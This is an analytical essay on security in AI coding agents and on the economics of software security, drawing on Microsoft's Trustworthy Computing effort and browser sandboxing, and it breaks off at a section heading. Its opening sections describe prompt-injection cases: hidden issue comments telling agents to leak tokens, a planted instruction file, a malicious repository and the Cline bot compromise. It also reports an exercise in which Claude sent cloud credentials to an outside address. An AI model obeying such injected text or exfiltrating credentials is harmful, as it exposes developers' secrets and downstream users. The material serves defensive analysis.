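# Security as a selling point in AI developer tools

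## Coding agents and the features meant to secure them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to finish a software task. Suppose a developer asks one, perhaps in a single sentence, to fix a bug that makes a program import every date from a spreadsheet one day early. The agent opens the repository (the folder holding the project's code and history), reads the bug report and the README, and finds the code that handles dates. It installs a package that the tests need, runs the tests, then changes a few lines and reruns them until they pass.

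JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used one daily. Anthropic's Claude Code led with about 39% of developers, followed by GitHub Copilot at 21%, OpenAI's Codex at 16% and Cursor at 12%.

The agent needs access to the machine to fix the date bug, but that access is usually much wider than the fix requires. Claude Code can reach the user's files, the network and the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a coding agent has limited usefulness without this access. Agents such as Cursor run commands with the same permissions as the signed-in user, according to NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*. So unless something stops them,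 the agent and the package it has just installed can also open the cloud passwords in the developer's home folder, read the source code of unrelated projects, and send any of it to any address on the internet.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, such as a bug report, so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's request and that material as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the form's contents to the database in a way that guarantees the database will never treat them as a command. A language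 model offers no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should concentrate on limiting what a system can do when an injection succeeds.

In July 2026, someone filed a bug report with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, about a crash involving API keys. A maintainer who opened the page saw an ordinary report, but the raw text, which the project's own agents receive, also contained a comment that GitHub never displays. The comment told the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

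Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found that report by searching 142.7 million public GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to code) for hidden text. They confirmed 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project runs. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none after they removed the hidden comments. These results suggest that attacks are rare and that a good model usually doesn't follow them. But the count is a minimum, because it leaves out instructions in plain view, such as an issue's title, and the search didn't cover private repositories, packages or the wider web.

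Outsiders can also attack agents through instruction files, pull requests and repositories. Agents take standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md, and David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, relays a report from the firm Forever Security, which found one planted in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. The firm stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file had got there. In NVIDIA's tests, Cursor blocked a direct attempt to inject a command through an issue but then installed a malicious package from a pull request. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a repository with nothing malicious in it. The agent followed normal-looking setup instructions, hit a routine error, and while handling it fetched the harmful part of the attack over the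 network, which gave an outsider control of the developer's machine.

### The protections on offer

Makers of coding agents offer seven main kinds of protection:

- Approval prompts ask the user to allow an action before the agent takes it.
- A sandbox is a boundary on what a program can read, write or connect to. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces it, whatever the model has decided to do.
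- Network limits restrict the addresses that the agent's commands can reach, often to a short list that the user or employer has allowed.
- Separate credentials keep the developer's real passwords and keys away from the agent. In the web version of Claude Code, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes it, a program outside the sandbox holds the real key to the code repository and attaches it only after checking what the agent is trying to send.
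- Activity logs record what the user asked for, what the agent did and who approved it, so that a security team can reconstruct an incident.
- Administrator controls let an employer fix settings that individual developers cannot change. OpenAI (2026) uses them on its own staff, who can run Codex only inside a sandbox and cannot send its traffic to sites on a blocked list.
- Training can make the model itself less likely to obey an outsider's text. The model developer does this before release, and the user has nothing to switch on.

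The features meant to secure coding agents are poor substitutes for one another. Approval prompts depend on a person paying attention, but Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of them and took less care as the prompts piled up. Models' trained resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, and none of 129 browser attack scenarios worked against Opus 5, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported from Anthropic's own tests.

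But trained resistance depends on the model detecting that an instruction came from the wrong person. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt's setup steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the model had nothing unusual to detect. A network limit would still have blocked the transfer, and a file boundary would have prevented Claude from reading the credentials.

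Many developers rely on something weaker than any of the seven, a plain-English rule in a file the agent reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and checked whether the product had a built-in control that could enforce each one. Only about 4 to 16% had a match, depending on how strictly one defines a match. The percentage is rough because the sample was not random and the extraction method missed about a third of the eligible rules. Claude Code can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that exact command, but it has no built-in control for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because someone or something must judge what counts as a secret. More worryingly, both rules look the same in the file, and the developer gets no sign of which one will hold. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes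 the same distinction for employers: writing company standards into the instruction file only records an intention, and the company needs managed settings to enforce them.

### Who pays and who suffers

Five parties have a stake in these choices. The model developer trains the model, and the tool maker builds the program around it and decides which commands run freely and when the user has to approve one. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, while JetBrains builds other companies' agents into its editors alongside its own. The others are the developer using the tool, the employer whose code and passwords are on the machine, and the third parties who later use the software.

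The model developer pays for training and the tool maker pays engineers to build a sandbox, but security features can also cause problems for customers. A programmer's legitimate command can fail because the sandbox blocked it. Security features can also raise the customer's bill. Codex can send risky requests to a second agent for review, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* notes that the extra model calls can add to usage. When Anthropic put Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, corporate security teams complained that their software could no longer monitor activity inside it. Anthropic responded by letting administrators collect logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

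A missing protection often harms someone other than the people who could have added it. Cline, another coding agent, used an AI bot to sort incoming issues on its repository. According to Antunovic's *Clinejection*, an attacker in February 2026 exploited the bot's weakness to prompt injection and published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, a public registry from which developers install packages. That version stayed up for about eight hours, drew roughly 4,000 downloads, and installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who had only updated their software. Tighter limits on the bot would have taken Cline's maintainers some effort. The people who ran the update had no say in how the bot was configured, and most of them probably did not know it existed. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller.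 Buyers also face information asymmetry, because the seller knows far more than they do about how well a protection works.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with government agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with 90% of professional developers using coding agents every week. Some of them surely work under tight restrictions, and JetBrains did not report how much access their agents have. But an ordinary use of these products is repairing a company's production code with the developer's own passwords within the agent's reach, which is not a low-risk task.

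### Available, on by default, in use

A protection spreads through a market in three stages. First, it is available, meaning users can turn it on. Then it is on by default, so people who never open the settings have it too. Finally, it is in use, meaning it constrains agents as they work. A protection stalls when it doesn't reach the third stage.

A vendor's announcement shows only that a feature is available. Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, and the trade press covered it as a security release, as in InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025). Yet according to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default. On Windows it works only if the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux layer, and if a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs without it unless someone has changed another setting. Even a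 careful reader could miss this, because Anthropic's own account of its containment work describes a sandbox in which "network is denied by default", which is true only after the user has turned the sandbox on.

Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off, but OpenAI also provides a single command-line option, with the alias "yolo", that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The figures vendors publish tend not to measure how many people work that way. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, which is a good reason to turn it on but doesn't measure how many people have.

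The word "security" also covers products that use AI to find flaws in code. OpenAI sells one called Codex Security, which scans a customer's repositories and is separate from the sandbox in Codex. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Need Built-In Security for Agentic Development Era*, reported that Ox Security pitched another at a London trade fair in June 2026, with security agents that would test every change as coding agents produced it. A company can have an excellent scanner and still run a coding agent that can read every password on the machine. It can buy a scanner by itself and compare its price with a rival's, but a sandbox usually comes as part of the agent, so a customer who wants a better one may have to switch agents.

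Sellers are more likely to supply protections that buyers want for reasons besides security. A sandbox that spares a developer most of the day's approval prompts would be useful even if prompt injection did not exist. Other protections offer only safety, and with one hidden attack per 3.3 million GitHub items, a customer without them will usually see nothing happen.

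## Why the market rewarded insecure software, 1970 to 2004

A customer can hardly tell whether a protection works if nothing visibly happens with or without it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes markets where buyers can't judge quality, using used cars as the example. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on sale. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

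This can destroy the market. Suppose cars are spread evenly in value from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At every other price, too, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers on average than the price. No cars are sold, even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

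### A lemons market in software

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought the argument to software in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He used it to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even when sellers compete.

In an invented example, companies sell coding tools for a monthly price per seat. A secure tool costs $30 to supply and is worth $40 to buyers, while an insecure one costs $15 and is worth $20. The secure tool is the better bargain because it leaves $10 after costs rather than $5. But if only a third of the tools on sale are secure and buyers can't tell which, a tool picked at random is worth a third of $40 plus two thirds of $20, or $26.67, and buyers will pay no more than that. Sellers of secure tools can't cover their $30, so they leave the market, and everyone who still buys gets an insecure tool.

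Secure sellers could cover their costs if they made up at least half the market, because the average tool would then be worth $30 or more. But I would not expect that to last. The problem is worse for software than for used cars, because a software company chooses how much to spend on security, while a car's owner is stuck with its quality. Any one company could save $15 a seat by cutting that spending and still charge the same price.

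A label that buyers trust fixes this market if it is cheap enough. When insecure tools sell at their cost of $15, buyers gain $5. A secure tool must offer buyers at least the same gain, so its maker can charge at most $35 and has less than $5 to spend on the label.

Security certifications were hard to trust. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government tested products it would itself rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the seller chooses and pays the laboratory, and so has a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them, though one would expect to find failures in disputed cases. Commercial certificates for websites were no more reliable. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* cites Benjamin Edelman's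 finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, but 8% of those certified by one large vendor were, since dubious companies had more reason to buy a certificate.

### Harm to outsiders

Even with a perfect label, buyers may reject a secure tool if other people would bear some of the losses it prevents. The secure tool in the example prevents $20 of losses a month. Suppose $12 of those losses would fall on third parties, such as the people who install the buyer's software, and the insecure tool is still worth $20 to its buyer. The secure tool is then worth only $28 to a fully informed buyer, who refuses to pay the $30 it costs. Yet replacing the insecure tool would cost $15 more and prevent $20 of losses, so society would gain $5 a seat.

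The economist Hal Varian noticed the same problem with antivirus software in 2000. In Anderson's retelling, computer owners might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines, but not even $1 to stop attackers from using them against Amazon or Microsoft. Those figures are illustrative, but Anderson also described a real case, cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. The countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't settle how much of the gap came from liability. It does show that a company can spend heavily on security and still have poor security when someone else pays for the failures.

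### Why companies shipped first and fixed later

Software markets also tend to produce one dominant company. A program's first copy may cost millions to write, and later copies almost nothing. People want the system that other people use, partly because developers write more programs for it (a network effect). Once customers have bought those programs and learned to use them, switching to another system is expensive (lock-in). A company can therefore gain far more by releasing a product early than by testing it well. Anderson described this strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it perfectly rational.

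Security can even reduce a new platform's value, because the company has to win over developers as well as users. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with an administrator's privileges or needed equally dangerous services, so the controls often had no effect. Enforcing them would have made work harder for the developers whose programs drew customers to Windows. Makers of coding agents face a similar choice between security and convenience when a sandbox blocks a legitimate command.

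Anderson and Moore also predict, in *Information Security Economics*, that once a company has become dominant, it will add security, perhaps more than its customers need, and will design it to make leaving harder. If they are right, a late burst of security spending does not prove that customers have started to get what they want.

### When sellers don't know either

The lemons argument assumes that the seller knows how good the product is. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that sellers of security don't. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can easily check that it prevents burglaries. Burglars don't take part in the tests, and they look for gaps the tests missed. Grigg concludes that neither buyers nor sellers know how good the product is, and that they trade "silver bullets", products that people believe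 in without good evidence.

Buyers in that position copy one another. After a break-in, competitors and the press will blame a company that lacked something everyone else had, so each company buys the standard products whether or not they work. Even switching to something better is risky, because they will blame the company for departing from the standard if anything goes wrong. Grigg thinks the cost of that blame often exceeds the direct cost of the break-in.

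This changes the remedy. If sellers know the quality of their products, a guarantee or an honest label can tell buyers. If they don't, someone has to find out first, and a certificate issued too early may only entrench existing practice. Grigg favours paying outsiders to find flaws and making companies disclose break-ins, as a California law began to do for lost personal data. He also points out that products that don't work look fine until attacks are frequent enough to expose them.

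Grigg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, but Anderson and Moore grant that in many cases "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is". The two accounts fit different facts about the same product. A company knows whether its firewall is on by default and could disclose that cheaply on a label, but it can't use a $5 label to disclose how many undiscovered flaws are in its code, because nobody knows.

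### Microsoft and the worms of 2001

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine), began attacking Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS). It infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Both exploited flaws for which patches had long existed, so they exposed customers' failure to install fixes as well as Microsoft's failure to prevent the flaws.

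The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both the Code Red and Nimda worms to look immediately for alternatives to Microsoft's IIS web server, advice The Register (2001) found strikingly blunt. Gartner analyst John Pescatore said in eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* that a company hit by Nimda had proved it couldn't keep up with the server's security problems. ZDNet's *Microsoft IIS miscast as network villain* replied that switching would be extremely costly and would do little about the underlying problems.

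Most customers kept using Microsoft's web server, IIS, after the Code Red worm. Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, found that IIS had disappeared from 80,000 internet addresses, but that only about 2,000 of them were running a competitor's server (Smith, 2001). Most of the others had apparently gone offline or behind tighter filters. *Netcraft on IIS* (Bekker, 2001) reported that 131,417 sites replaced IIS in October. Figures in InternetNews (2002) imply that Microsoft's servers still ran about 10 million sites a year later, so the October departures came to little more than 1% of that number.

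Large customers could also stay and complain. In October 2001 John Gilligan, then the US Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said that government agencies should demand safer software and be willing to pay for it (Route Fifty, *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software*, 2001). He also objected to default settings that left products open to attack. By March 2002 he oversaw a technology budget of $6 billion a year and had told Microsoft's senior executives that the Air Force would take its business to whoever offered better security (Acohido, *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft*, 2002).

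### The memo and the firewall

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees about "Trustworthy Computing". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full. Gates wrote that employees who had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem should fix the problem. His reasons were largely commercial. Microsoft was relying on .NET, a new platform for connected software and web services, and customers would not use it unless they trusted it. As products became more connected, a flaw in one of them could also damage customers' opinion of the whole company.

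The change had begun before the memo. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms made some customers rethink their use of IIS, and that the .NET team stopped development late in 2001 to look for security bugs. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top.

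Schneier (2002), a security specialist, couldn't tell whether the memo was a real change or "just another marketing tactic". But Gates then had 7,000 programmers spend February searching Windows for security holes, and Microsoft delayed its next server release. A year later the critic Russ Cooper believed that Gates was serious, but he told Redmond Channel Partner that customers' computers were no safer in 2002 than in 2001 and that marketing still dominated the company's culture (*Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, 2003).

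The firewall in Windows XP is a good test of how much had changed, because Microsoft had already built it. A firewall blocks unwanted network traffic. XP had included one since 2001, but it was off unless the user or a setup wizard turned it on. eWeek's *Windows XP SP2s Firewall Will Be in Your Face* dismissed this first version as an item on a checklist of features. Microsoft didn't announce that the firewall would be on by default until August 2003, 19 months after the memo, when another worm, Blaster, had spread through XP machines.

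Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy, maintained that leaving the firewall off had probably been right when XP first shipped (Bekker, 2003, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*). He had a case, because the firewall did cause trouble. On a mailing list for network operators, an employee of an internet provider predicted that help desks would have customers turn it off in about 30 seconds, as his own staff were already doing (Weaver, 2003, *Microsoft to ship new versions with firewall enabled*).

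Service Pack 2, a large update to XP that Microsoft released in 2004, turned the firewall on by default for every connection, three years after the firewall first became available. The update also removed some of the reasons people had to switch it off. Microsoft (2004) explained that users could now allow a program by name, without knowing which network ports it used, and that administrators could set the rules for a whole company centrally. Microsoft still warned IT departments that some applications might have trouble.

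### Customers, reputation or dominance

Lost sales can't explain much of Microsoft's change, because so few customers left. Complaints alone can't explain it either, because users had been complaining loudly for quite some time, according to Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002). The worms made the failures public and linked them to Microsoft, as one would expect of frequent attacks from Grigg's argument.

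The Air Force's threat to leave was probably weaker than it sounded. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004) relayed a report that the Air Force had considered open-source software but balked at the cost of switching. Instead it combined its Microsoft contracts into one deal worth roughly $500 million. Gilligan could still bargain over the terms of staying, and he had a better argument than the threat to leave. In SC Media's *How to cut patchwork… and save a cool $100m*, he said that the Air Force was spending more on patching its systems than on the software itself, and would rather put that money towards better software.

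Reputation is the best-documented explanation, since Gates gave it as a reason before anyone could know whether customers would leave in large numbers. Akerlof described the same mechanism for brand names, where a disappointed customer can retaliate by refusing the company's next product. Microsoft's next product in 2002 was .NET. The evidence comes mostly from Microsoft's own people, who had good reason to present the change as concern for customers, but the delayed release and the month of programmers' time are harder to dismiss as publicity.

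Lock-in had let Microsoft neglect security for years without losing many customers. But its market dominance also meant that a worm's victims were largely its own customers, so some of the harm came back to the company. During one outbreak, Microsoft had to bus engineers, many of them working on the next version of Windows, to its call centre to help people clean their machines, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014).

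Anderson and Moore's prediction that dominant companies add security to trap their customers fits only part of Microsoft's behavior. When Microsoft's chief technology officer said that security would take precedence over compatibility with older products, eWeek's *Microsoft Priority No. 1* asked whether the company meant to force customers to buy upgrades. But the prediction doesn't fit the firewall well, because Microsoft added it to a product that people already owned. A simpler explanation is that Microsoft already dominated the desktop market and could pause development for a month without much risk. A smaller company with close competitors would have risked losing the market, and most of the people it protected from a worm would have been other companies' customers.

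## Browser sandboxing and site isolation, 2006 to 2021

When Google released Chrome in September 2008, Internet Explorer led the browser market and Firefox was taking share from it. Chrome had no users, and anyone who tried it could easily leave because browsers were free and took minutes to install. Even without Microsoft's dominance, Google put security first, shipping every copy of Chrome with a sandbox that was on by default. Firefox, which had far more users when Chrome launched, did not get a sandbox until 2016.

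### How Chrome divided the browser

Most browsers in 2008 ran as a single program with all of the user's permissions. The code that interpreted whatever a website sent was complicated and had a long history of security flaws. An attacker who knew of an unpatched flaw could build a page that took control of the browser, and could then read the visitor's files or install software.

Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe how Chromium, the open-source code on which Google bases Chrome, splits the browser in two. The rendering engine interprets web pages inside a sandbox. The browser kernel runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions, and looks after files, saved passwords, the network and the screen. Loading a page takes four steps:

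1. The kernel downloads the page and hands it to the rendering engine without interpreting it.
2. The engine interprets the page, runs any programs in it and draws the result as an image in memory.
3. The kernel copies that image to the screen, and passes the user's clicks and typing back to the engine.
4. If the page needs anything else, such as a picture from another website, the engine asks the kernel, which checks the request before fetching it.

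Before Windows lets a program open a file, it checks the program's security token, which records its permissions. The sandbox gives the rendering engine a token that fails almost every check, so an attacker who takes over the engine can't open the user's files and has to send requests to the browser kernel, as an ordinary page does.

Some pages need a file, for instance when someone attaches a photograph to an email. When the user chooses a file in the ordinary file window, Chromium's browser kernel treats that choice as permission to upload that file and no other. Because there is no separate approval prompt, users don't develop the habit of clicking "yes" that users of Claude Code developed.

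Researchers had already built browsers with stricter boundaries, but these browsers broke websites or needed help from site operators. SubOS isolated every page with a different address, which broke many sites. Tahoma gave a site its own virtual machine, but only if the operator published a file describing the site. Chromium's designers required websites to work unchanged, because a browser's usefulness depends on the sites it can display. Their engine passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and they also visited the 500 most popular websites and fixed the problems they found.

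The rule limited what the sandbox could protect. Ordinary pages include pictures and other material from many websites, so the kernel had to let the engine request almost any web address. The design kept attackers away from the user's disk, but an attacker who controlled the engine could still steal the cookies that keep people logged in to their email or bank. Shortly before the first release, the team found a bug that let a malicious document make the engine request any address. The kernel blocked these requests when they were for files on the user's disk but allowed them when they were for pages on other websites.

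To estimate the benefit of Chromium's design, Barth and colleagues took the 129 security flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and worked out where each would have been in Chromium. They placed 87 in the rendering engine. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been in the engine, where the sandbox would have contained the damage. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and the researchers could not place the other five. Sandboxing more of the browser would not have helped much with those 11, because eight came from passing unchecked input to the operating system rather than from memory errors.

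People who worked for Google at the time estimated that the design would have contained about 70% of the worst flaws. They admitted that counting flaws is a crude measure, because a single entry for Firefox could stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs, and companies did not have to publish flaws they had found themselves.

The count is also of little use for judging the security of plug-ins, the add-in programs that played video and games inside web pages. Chromium ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Adobe's Flash Player used the webcam and microphone and wrote to the disk, partly to update itself, so confining it could have broken the sites that relied on it. Users could start Chromium with an option that put plug-ins in the sandbox, but the designers warned that this might make the plug-ins unstable. An attacker who exploited a flaw in Flash could bypass the sandbox,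 Chrome's best-known protection. Google later built a sandbox for Flash.

Microsoft shipped a browser sandbox first. Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, had a "protected mode" on Windows Vista that stopped a hijacked browser from writing to the user's files. The browser could still read them, so an attacker could copy a confidential document and send it away.

### Firefox and its add-ons

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, started work in 2009 on a browser that runs as several processes. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. A browser needs at least two processes to sandbox web pages without restricting the rest of the browser. Mozilla put the project, called Electrolysis, on hold in 2011 and resumed it in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla sets plan to dump Firefox add-ons, move to Chrome-like extensions*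 (2015).

The extra processes needed more memory than many users' computers had, but add-ons were a harder problem. Add-ons are small programs that people install to change how the browser works, and Firefox let them change almost anything. An add-on that increased the contrast of a page, for example, could alter the page directly. Once the page ran in a separate process, the add-on had to send it a message and wait for an answer. Developers had to rewrite their add-ons to work this way, which was impossible for some add-ons.

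Chrome avoided this problem because it launched without add-ons. When Google added them later, it limited them to functions it could keep working while changing the rest of the browser. Mozilla tried to move its add-on developers to a similar system called Jetpack. Mozilla co-founder Brendan Eich later said, in InternetNews' *Mozilla Set to Revive Electrolysis for Firefox Process Threading*, that the first attempt at Electrolysis had suffered from the belief that Mozilla could "wave a wand" and replace every add-on. While Electrolysis was paused, Mozilla worked on making Firefox feel as fast as Chrome without redesigning it.

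gHacks' *Firefox Electrolysis (multi-process) won't come out this year* (November 2015) listed NoScript, Adblock Plus, Ghostery and LastPass among the popular add-ons that were still incompatible with Electrolysis, Firefox's multi-process mode. NoScript blocks scripts on web pages, Ghostery blocks trackers and LastPass stores passwords. If Mozilla had released Electrolysis then, some of its most security-conscious users would have had to give up protections they had chosen to get a new one that wasn't visible to them.

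Mozilla therefore started with users who had no add-ons and did not use accessibility software. With Firefox 48 in August 2016, it turned on Electrolysis for 1% of this group, then for the rest. Later releases extended it to users with compatible add-ons, according to the schedule in Mozilla's *Electrolysis*, and Firefox 57 dropped support for the old kind of add-on in November 2017. Mozilla decided not to bring Electrolysis to Windows XP or Vista.

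A separate process can still have all the user's permissions, so process separation alone does not make a sandbox. Firefox first sandboxed web pages on Windows in version 50, released in late 2016, eight years after Chrome introduced its sandbox. Mozilla's Asa Dotzler described Firefox's sandbox in The Register's *Firefox to give all extensions their own process in January* as groundwork that Mozilla had not yet hardened.

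Compatibility explains the delay better than indifference does. Mozilla's developers had known for years that Firefox needed several processes, and Mozilla had no shareholders pressing it to put features first. But many people used Firefox for its add-ons, which the new design would break. Microsoft had faced the same difficulty with the access controls in Windows NT. A newcomer like Chrome has no old software to break, and this security advantage is missing from the dominance argument.

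### Why people switched to Chrome

Chrome's share of desktop browsing grew from nothing to 51.7% by January 2015, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter, while Internet Explorer fell to 21.1% and Firefox to 18.7%. A rival firm with a much smaller sample of websites still put Internet Explorer far ahead. *The rise of Chrome* (Tamary and Feitelson, 2015) examined whether technical quality could explain the change by running five years of versions of the three browsers through the same tests. Chrome was usually faster and followed web standards more closely. At launch, it ran one standard set of JavaScript tasks five times as fast as Internet Explorer 8. It also led on a test of security features for most of the period, with Firefox last.

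They also asked 254 people to rate the importance of 25 browser features from 1 to 5. Opinion on sandboxing was almost evenly split, with 98 people giving it a 4 or 5 and 97 giving it a 1 or 2. Far more people gave a 4 or 5 to being able to keep browsing after a site or plug-in crashed (198) and to warnings about malicious sites (191). The respondents did care about security, but they rated warnings they might see well above a restriction that would stay invisible to them. They were recruited from Reddit and computer science students' Facebook groups, so they probably knew more about sandboxing than the average user, who may have valued it less.

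Chrome's crash protection and sandbox came from the same design. If each tab has its own process, a crash in one tab leaves the others running, and the operating system can also take away that process's permissions. Google could promote the crash protection, which users would notice, and include the sandbox, which they wouldn't, with little extra work. Mozilla made a similar case to users. *The “Why” of Electrolysis* lists responsiveness, stability and performance as benefits before security, and spends more words reassuring readers about memory use, which Mozilla expected to rise by 10 to 20%, than it does on security.

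Tamary and Feitelson did not ask people why they changed browsers. A later British survey comes closer, although it is mainly about phone browsers. For *Mobile Browsers Quantitative Consumer Research*, Hamlyn and Luckwell (2024) surveyed 3,060 smartphone owners on behalf of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. Among those who said they preferred their main browser, 65% cited familiarity, 27% speed and 18% security features. About seven in ten people mainly used a browser that had come with their phone. In interviews before the survey, people generally did not think browsers differed, even if they had used several.

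Market shares don't suggest that sandboxing won many users. Internet Explorer had a partial sandbox and lost most of its share, Firefox had none and also lost share, and Chrome had the strongest one and grew. Chrome's speed and Google's advertising fit that growth better, though Tamary and Feitelson could not separate the effect of advertising from that of technical quality. Some people surely chose Chrome for its security, but the evidence suggests that most wanted it for other reasons and got the sandbox with it.

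### Two tests with two winners

Google tried to make security a selling point. It paid the security consultancy Accuvant to compare Chrome, Internet Explorer and Firefox, and the study, published in December 2011, ranked Chrome first. NSS Labs, a company that tested browsers and antivirus software, told CIO that the study was flawed and part of a campaign against Firefox.

Accuvant's researchers assumed that an attacker would eventually take over the browser, and measured what the attacker could do next. Moyer and Smith summarised the Windows 7 results in *Showcase Showdown*. An attacker inside Chrome's sandbox could do hardly anything, while one in Internet Explorer could read most of what was on the machine, and one in Firefox could do whatever the user could.

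NSS Labs measured an earlier stage of an attack, when the browser can still warn the user about a malicious site. In its tests, Internet Explorer caught 96% of malicious sites and Chrome about 13%, Dark Reading (2012) reported. Accuvant's researchers tried to replicate this result and couldn't. They checked an average of 3,086 live malicious addresses a day, taken from public lists, against Google's and Microsoft's blocklists. Google's list matched 404 and Microsoft's 405, about 13% each.

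Vikram Phatak, NSS Labs' chief technology officer, argued that a company that pays for a test will shape its method. He complained that Accuvant had ignored a Firefox feature that blocks many attacks, given too little weight to frequent updates and not used real malware. NSS Labs had itself tested browsers with Microsoft's money, though Phatak said it had stopped. Accuvant's researchers replied that Google had left the method entirely to them, and they published their tools and data so that anyone could repeat the work.

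Each test favoured the browser whose maker had invested in what it measured. A blocklist is no help in a test where every attack gets through, so the sandbox matters enormously there, but a browser can win on its blocklist alone if every attack comes from a site that could have been listed. Two professional laboratories could therefore both have reported their results honestly and still produced opposite rankings. To choose between the browsers, a buyer would need to know how often each kind of attack happens and how much damage it does, which neither test measured.

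NSS Labs also made the more serious accusation that Google was keeping its best data on malicious sites for itself. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all relied on Google's list of these sites, but over 11 days in late 2011, Chrome's blocking rate in NSS Labs' tests rose from 8% to 40% while the rates for Firefox and Safari fell below 2%. Google did not respond to CIO's request for comment, and a jump in one laboratory's tests does not establish the motive. Still, Firefox's makers depended on a competitor for part of their users' protection and could not easily check whether Google was sharing all its data.

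Google and Microsoft both used favorable test results as advertising. Chromium's *Security Brag Sheet*, the Chrome team's list of its security achievements, includes the Accuvant study and calls the firm "respected", but doesn't mention that Google paid for the work. Microsoft hosts a copy of NSS Labs' *Web Browser Security Malware Protection 2020* (2020), in which Microsoft Edge blocked 98.5% of malware and Chrome blocked 86.0%.

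### A separate process for each site

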